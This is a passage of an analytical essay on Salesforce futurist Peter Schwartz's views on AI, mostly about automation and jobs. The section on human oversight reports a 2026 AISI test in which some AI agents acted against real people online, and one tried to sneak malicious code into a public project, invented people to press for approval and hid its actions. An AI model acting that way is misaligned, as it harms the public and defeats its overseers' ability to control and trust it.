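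His account of the competition was incomplete. He said most of the activity was in the United States, with a few other places such as Japan, Singapore and Australia, and that Mistral was Europe's only really successful AI company. But DeepL in Germany and Synthesia in Britain were also doing well. He also left out China, where DeepSeek had released a model that January. According to the Government Office for Science, training it cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent.

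Schwartz attributed Europe's position to its attitude to risk. He said the average American values new things and will take risks to get them, while most Europeans value what they already have. In his view, Europeans live very well after two enormous wars and don't want anybody to spoil it. He added that Americans fail just as often but have much greater opportunities. He offered no evidence for this. Socher also thought Europeans lacked the will to change, but he listed cheap energy, chip factories, access to data and venture capital as factors too.

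Socher also complained that European media dwell on "Terminator scenarios", and that Europeans who hear of a 1% chance that AI kills everyone conclude that they should stop all AI. Schwartz spoke next and neither agreed nor disagreed. Socher has a point about Europe acting alone, because stopping there would do little to reduce the danger while others carried on. But a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason to take the warning seriously. The case for American risk-taking also assumes that failure is survivable, as it is when a startup goes bankrupt and somebody else can learn from it and try again.

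### *WarGames* and people in the loop

At Dreamforce in 2024, Asseo asked what it would mean for society to give agents more autonomy. Schwartz said that agents would be everywhere, working in the background, and that the key phrase was "You don't have to think about it". But he still wanted people in the loop, and illustrated why with *WarGames*, a 1983 film he had helped write. Near the end, screens in a military command centre show Soviet missiles approaching, and a computer scientist tells the staff that they are looking at a computer hallucination. Schwartz said that a human had recognised that this was a game and not reality, and that people would often need to step in like this to keep agents aligned with human intentions.

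Soon after the film, in September 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The rest of the film is less reassuring about human control, because it shows that a person in the loop has to be able to stop the machine as well as notice the mistake. The computer is in charge of the missiles because too many officers failed to turn their launch keys in a drill. After the scientist sees through the fake attack, the computer keeps trying to launch real missiles, and nobody can safely switch it off. It stops only after playing enough noughts and crosses against itself to learn that some games have no winner.

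*WarGames* is also a better example than Kahn's book of a warning that led to planning. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Reagan watched it and asked his senior general whether something like it could happen. The general later told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

Human oversight was tested more directly in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found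 no evidence of lasting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the episode is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

The maintainer did what Schwartz says people will need to do, but he was a member of the public whom nobody had asked to supervise an AI. The institute's own staff learned of the behaviour from a general security alert about three days after it began. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI examined why the model behind the worst case had attempted its attack, and treated the episode as a failure of alignment. Rules for high-consequence uses would not obviously have prevented it, because this was a test and no customer was using the system.

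Vigilance also takes a lot of staff time. If the bank's agents took 10,000 actions a day and a person spent 30 seconds checking each one, checking a single day's actions would take about 83 hours, or more than ten working days. The bank would have to keep much of the staff it had hoped to do without. In practice it would check only the riskiest actions, and it would need a way to identify them. That is much harder when an agent hides what it is doing, as the one in the institute's test did.

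The article on AGI that Schwartz wrote with Savarese has the same tension. In it, Salesforce counted "runaway AIs unleashing apocalyptic scenarios" among the legitimate concerns about AI. The two men called for human oversight, ethical frameworks and global cooperation, but they also expected AGI to work with less human supervision, "ideally none". They may have meant that people would oversee the system as a whole without checking each task. The specific safeguards they listed were protections against wrong decisions, incompetence and attackers who take control of a system, and laws to settle who pays for mistakes. None of these deals with a runaway AI, meaning one that escapes control by its own actions.

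## What he says AI will do to jobs

Schwartz told Carmichael in 2023, "I don't think AI's going to take a lot of jobs". He called the fear of job losses exaggerated and said AI would enhance many jobs. He had already told CNBC at the Singapore FinTech Festival, probably in 2018, that AI was not going to replace people, according to EM360Tech's *AI will make people “far more capable,” Salesforce exec claims*. He made the argument at length in Salesforce's *Why AI Will Create Jobs* (2020), which first appeared in the magazine *Strategy + Business*.

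### The bank typists

Schwartz argues mainly from history. He told Carmichael that in the 1950s the back room of a bank was full of women typing customers' statements. Mainframe computers took over the typing, and those jobs disappeared. But the banks grew, and the women moved into better-paid jobs there, such as working as tellers. Some became executives. The economy grew too, and other women found work in its expanding service industries. Schwartz said that nobody misses the typing jobs and that we are now in another such moment.

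The 2020 article explains why the banks might have grown. When a machine makes something cheaper, people buy more of it. Air travel, for example, was once a luxury but is now a normal expense, and many workers help to provide it. Schwartz's banking example is the cash machine. It reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the total number of tellers rose.

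This works only while demand grows fast enough. If cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch from 20 to 13, to use invented figures, a bank with 100 branches would have to open 54 more to employ as many tellers as before. American banks opened many branches, but later their customers moved to websites and phones, and the number of tellers has fallen by more than a third since about 2010. The fall was well under way when Salesforce republished the article. The decline doesn't refute Schwartz, who expects people to find different work, but it makes tellers a poor example of a job that survived automation.

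He gave no figures for how many typists did well, but there is better evidence on a similar group. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross traced American telephone operators, most of them young women, as AT&T replaced manual switchboards with mechanical ones between 1920 and 1940. The next generation of young women was just as likely to have work, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But women who were already operators were more likely to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid occupations ten years later. If the typists fared similarly, Schwartz is right about the economy as a whole but too optimistic about the typists themselves.

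Some of his statistics are also shaky. He told Carmichael that manufacturing once employed 65% of workers and now employs 15% or 20%. Manufacturing's share of nonfarm jobs in the United States peaked at just under 40% during the Second World War and is now about 8%. In the 2020 article he noted that the share of working-age Americans with a job rose from 55% in 1950 to 60% in 2015, despite new machines. Women entering paid work account for that rise, since the share of men with jobs fell. The economy created enough work for a large group of newcomers, which helps his case, but we can learn little from the figure about the workers whom machines displaced.

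### Tasks and jobs

On Inside CVC in 2025, the host quoted Benioff as saying that AI does 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce. Schwartz replied that the figure applied to certain functions and kinds of jobs, not to the whole company. He said AI replaces some of the tasks within a job, but not necessarily the job itself.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't by itself mean that anyone's job is safe. If AI does 40% of the work in a department of 100 people, 60 people can do the rest. The other 40 keep their jobs only if the company finds other work for them or demand for the department's work grows by two-thirds.

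It also matters whose tasks disappear. When AI saved Schwartz two days on his energy paper, it was helping an expert who had analysed energy systems for years and could tell whether its plans made sense. He said the creative challenge was to interpret the results and write a paper around them. In many organisations a junior analyst would have spent those two days on the tables and learned to judge such plans by making them.

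### What he expects people to keep doing

Schwartz thinks taste, judgment, trust and creativity are uniquely human abilities that will create new work in the near future. His example of taste was his wife's painting. He said an AI might call it a good representation of an orchid but wouldn't call it beautiful, because an AI doesn't know what beauty means.

Any chatbot will in fact call a painting beautiful if someone shows it one. His better point is that the compliment means less coming from a machine. That would still hold if AI improved, because it depends on what people want from each other. *In the Agentic Era, Human Imagination Must Shape the Jobs of Tomorrow* (2025), by his colleagues on Salesforce's futures team, makes a similar argument that customers may prefer a person even where AI outperforms people. Chess players still earn prize money decades after computers overtook them,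 but very few people make a living from chess.

Claims about what machines cannot do are riskier, as his record shows. In the 2020 article, he wrote that machines would remain poor at complex problem solving and that innovation would stay almost impossible to delegate to them. In January 2024, he and Savarese wrote in Salesforce's article on AGI that LLMs were already beating human experts on a range of problem-solving tasks. The four abilities he named in 2025 did not include complex problem solving.

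His most specific new occupation is the "trust accountant". Just as accountants check a company's books, trust accountants would check that developers had used proper training data and that the AI worked as it should, perhaps because new regulations required it. Some such work will surely exist, and it would fit with his wish for developers to be open about training. It is less clear that it would employ many people. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 30 million words a year. At that rate, it would take more than 33,000 people a year to read a trillion words, a modest training set by current standards. No company would pay for that, so a few people would sample the data and use AI to check the rest.

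In May 2025, while in Singapore for the ATxSummit conference, Schwartz told Business Insider that empathy was the most important skill for employees, ahead of coding. He said AI would handle routine work, so working well with other people would matter more, though he admitted that empathy is hard to measure. His emphasis had changed since the 2020 article, which used a shortage of programmers, with fewer than 50,000 American computer science graduates for 500,000 open jobs, as evidence that the real problem was a lack of skilled workers.

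His optimism depends on mass retraining, which only helps if there are jobs to train for. The same article warned that without retraining the gap between rich and poor would widen and politics would become less stable. He expects AI to help retrain people. On the podcast he said that AI tutors improve results by 30% to 40%, mostly among weaker students, though he gave no source.

### Whether new work will keep appearing

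Schwartz answers that "we find new things to do". His argument depends on new work appearing that people do better than machines whenever machines take over old work. That held for the typists because a mainframe could print a statement but couldn't talk to a customer at the counter.

An economist would point out that even if AI were better at everything, people could still find work wherever AI was too expensive or in short supply. But that work might not pay well. If an AI could do a trust accountant's work for $3 an hour, few employers would pay a person much more unless customers insisted on a person or the law required one. Everyone could then have a job while wages fell, whereas the typists, in Schwartz's telling, ended up earning more.

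The article on AGI makes the assumption much harder to defend. In it, Schwartz and Savarese wrote that AI would eventually aid or replace any routine human cognitive activity, and that machines in warehouses, factories and farms would "take the baton from human operators". They also described AGI designing new products and understanding people well enough to become a friend. Those abilities include creativity and much of the empathy Schwartz later recommended to employees, even though the word "routine" seems to leave the more interesting work to people.

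The AGI they described would also learn in real time across every field, so it could learn any new occupation as soon as it appeared. A growing bank in 1960 had to hire people as tellers because nothing else could do the job. With AGI, a company that needed a thousand trust accountants could train one system and copy it. The history of automation is a weak guide to AGI's effect on jobs, because no earlier machine could learn the new jobs that workers moved into.

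Horses are the usual cautionary example. Their numbers in the United States kept rising for decades after the railways arrived, because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the station. Then engines became small enough for cars and tractors, and the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. People are in a stronger position than horses because they own property, vote and often like to deal with other people. Those advantages might give them an income in a world with AGI, though not necessarily from a job.

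The article doesn't contradict what Schwartz said on the podcast if he thinks AGI is beyond the near future, but his reassurance about jobs then applies only until AGI arrives. The article lists job displacement as a legitimate concern about AI but offers no remedy.

On the podcast, Socher distinguished more clearly between the short and the long term. He said AI would put pressure on the system at first, but he was very optimistic that people would eventually find new jobs, even if nobody could predict them. He also worried that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would leave people without the meaning that work gives them. Schwartz said he basically agreed with Socher and added that people had predicted the end of work before. He said this before Socher mentioned the short-term pressure, and a host changed the subject after Socher's remark.

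### Young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for that pressure in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks were to LLMs, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

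Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no mass loss of jobs. But from 2022 to 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

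Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. The decline was mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it to support their own work, employment was flat or rising. This fits Schwartz's emphasis on tasks and his claim that AI will enhance many jobs. But this time the next generation is having trouble getting in, while people who already have jobs are fairly secure. In the case of the telephone operators, the women already in the job suffered and the next generation adapted.

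The pattern also complicates his advice about empathy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people lost ground in occupations based on knowledge that can be written down, while experienced workers gained in those based on knowledge learned through practice. Schwartz is probably right to steer people towards skills that textbooks can't teach, but people tend to learn those skills in their first jobs, which employers are cutting back.

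The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. It remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before ChatGPT was released. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

French data suggest a similar trend. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) says the study covered more than 1,500 occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively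 did not differ significantly from others in total employment. A hiring freeze of this kind is easy to miss in the overall figures because it doesn't involve layoffs.

The French workers most exposed to AI closely resemble Schwartz's typists. According to *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026), women hold about 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs, compared with 49.5% of all jobs, and accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top the list.

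Canadian data are a useful check on both studies. Statistics Canada found in November 2026 that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, was holding it down. MoneySense titled its article *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The American gap is harder to explain by a weak economy, because young Americans' employment in less exposed jobs grew.

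### Salesforce's own staff

Schwartz expected service centres to be the first to change. In August 2025, Benioff said that Salesforce, Schwartz's employer, had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 (Angelo, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won’t kill entry-level jobs*). Salesforce said at the time that it had moved hundreds of support workers into areas such as sales and professional services. This matches the typist story on a small scale, but the hundreds of workers moved are far fewer than the 4,000 support jobs cut.

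The company's hiring since then has been mixed. Benioff said its AI agents were so capable that he wouldn't hire more software developers or service agents in the 2026 fiscal year, but he did hire more salespeople to meet demand. In February 2026 the company cut fewer than 1,000 roles, including some in marketing, data analysis and Agentforce. In April Benioff announced that it was hiring 1,000 graduates and interns to work on its AI products. The growth in sales jobs supports Schwartz's view that people will do the work that depends on trust. The halt in hiring developers fits his advice about coding but counts against the shortage he described in 2020. The slowdown in programming jobs extends beyond Salesforce. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, found that employment in computer programming fell over two years in France and the United States while the industry's output kept growing.

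Salesforce may be overstating AI's role in its own job cuts. DG Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, warned in June 2026 that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Salesforce has an additional motive to credit AI because it sells AI agents, and a support department that runs on half the staff helps it market them.

### Testing a long-run claim

These employment figures can't settle whether Schwartz is right in the long run. They cover less than four years, while the growth that absorbed his typists took decades, and DG Trésor describes companies' use of AI as still modest. The figures are also better at detecting job losses than new occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted workers using a list of occupations from 2010, so their study could easily miss any new kinds of work already emerging. A trust accountant, for example, would probably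 be counted as an ordinary accountant.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests his assumption more directly, because it measures what machines can do rather than whom employers hire. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, though agents have improved a good deal since then.

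These are whole projects, so the more of them agents can complete, the less the distinction between tasks and jobs protects workers. Many of these projects are creative. On the podcast he described how his son, who writes video games, uses AI to sketch a pirate and takes the sketch to an artist, who then has a head start. If an agent could deliver the finished artwork, his son might no longer need the artist.

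The index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, where Schwartz expects people to keep their advantage. Freelancers who rely on that advantage have to persuade clients to keep paying for it once AI can produce the finished files.
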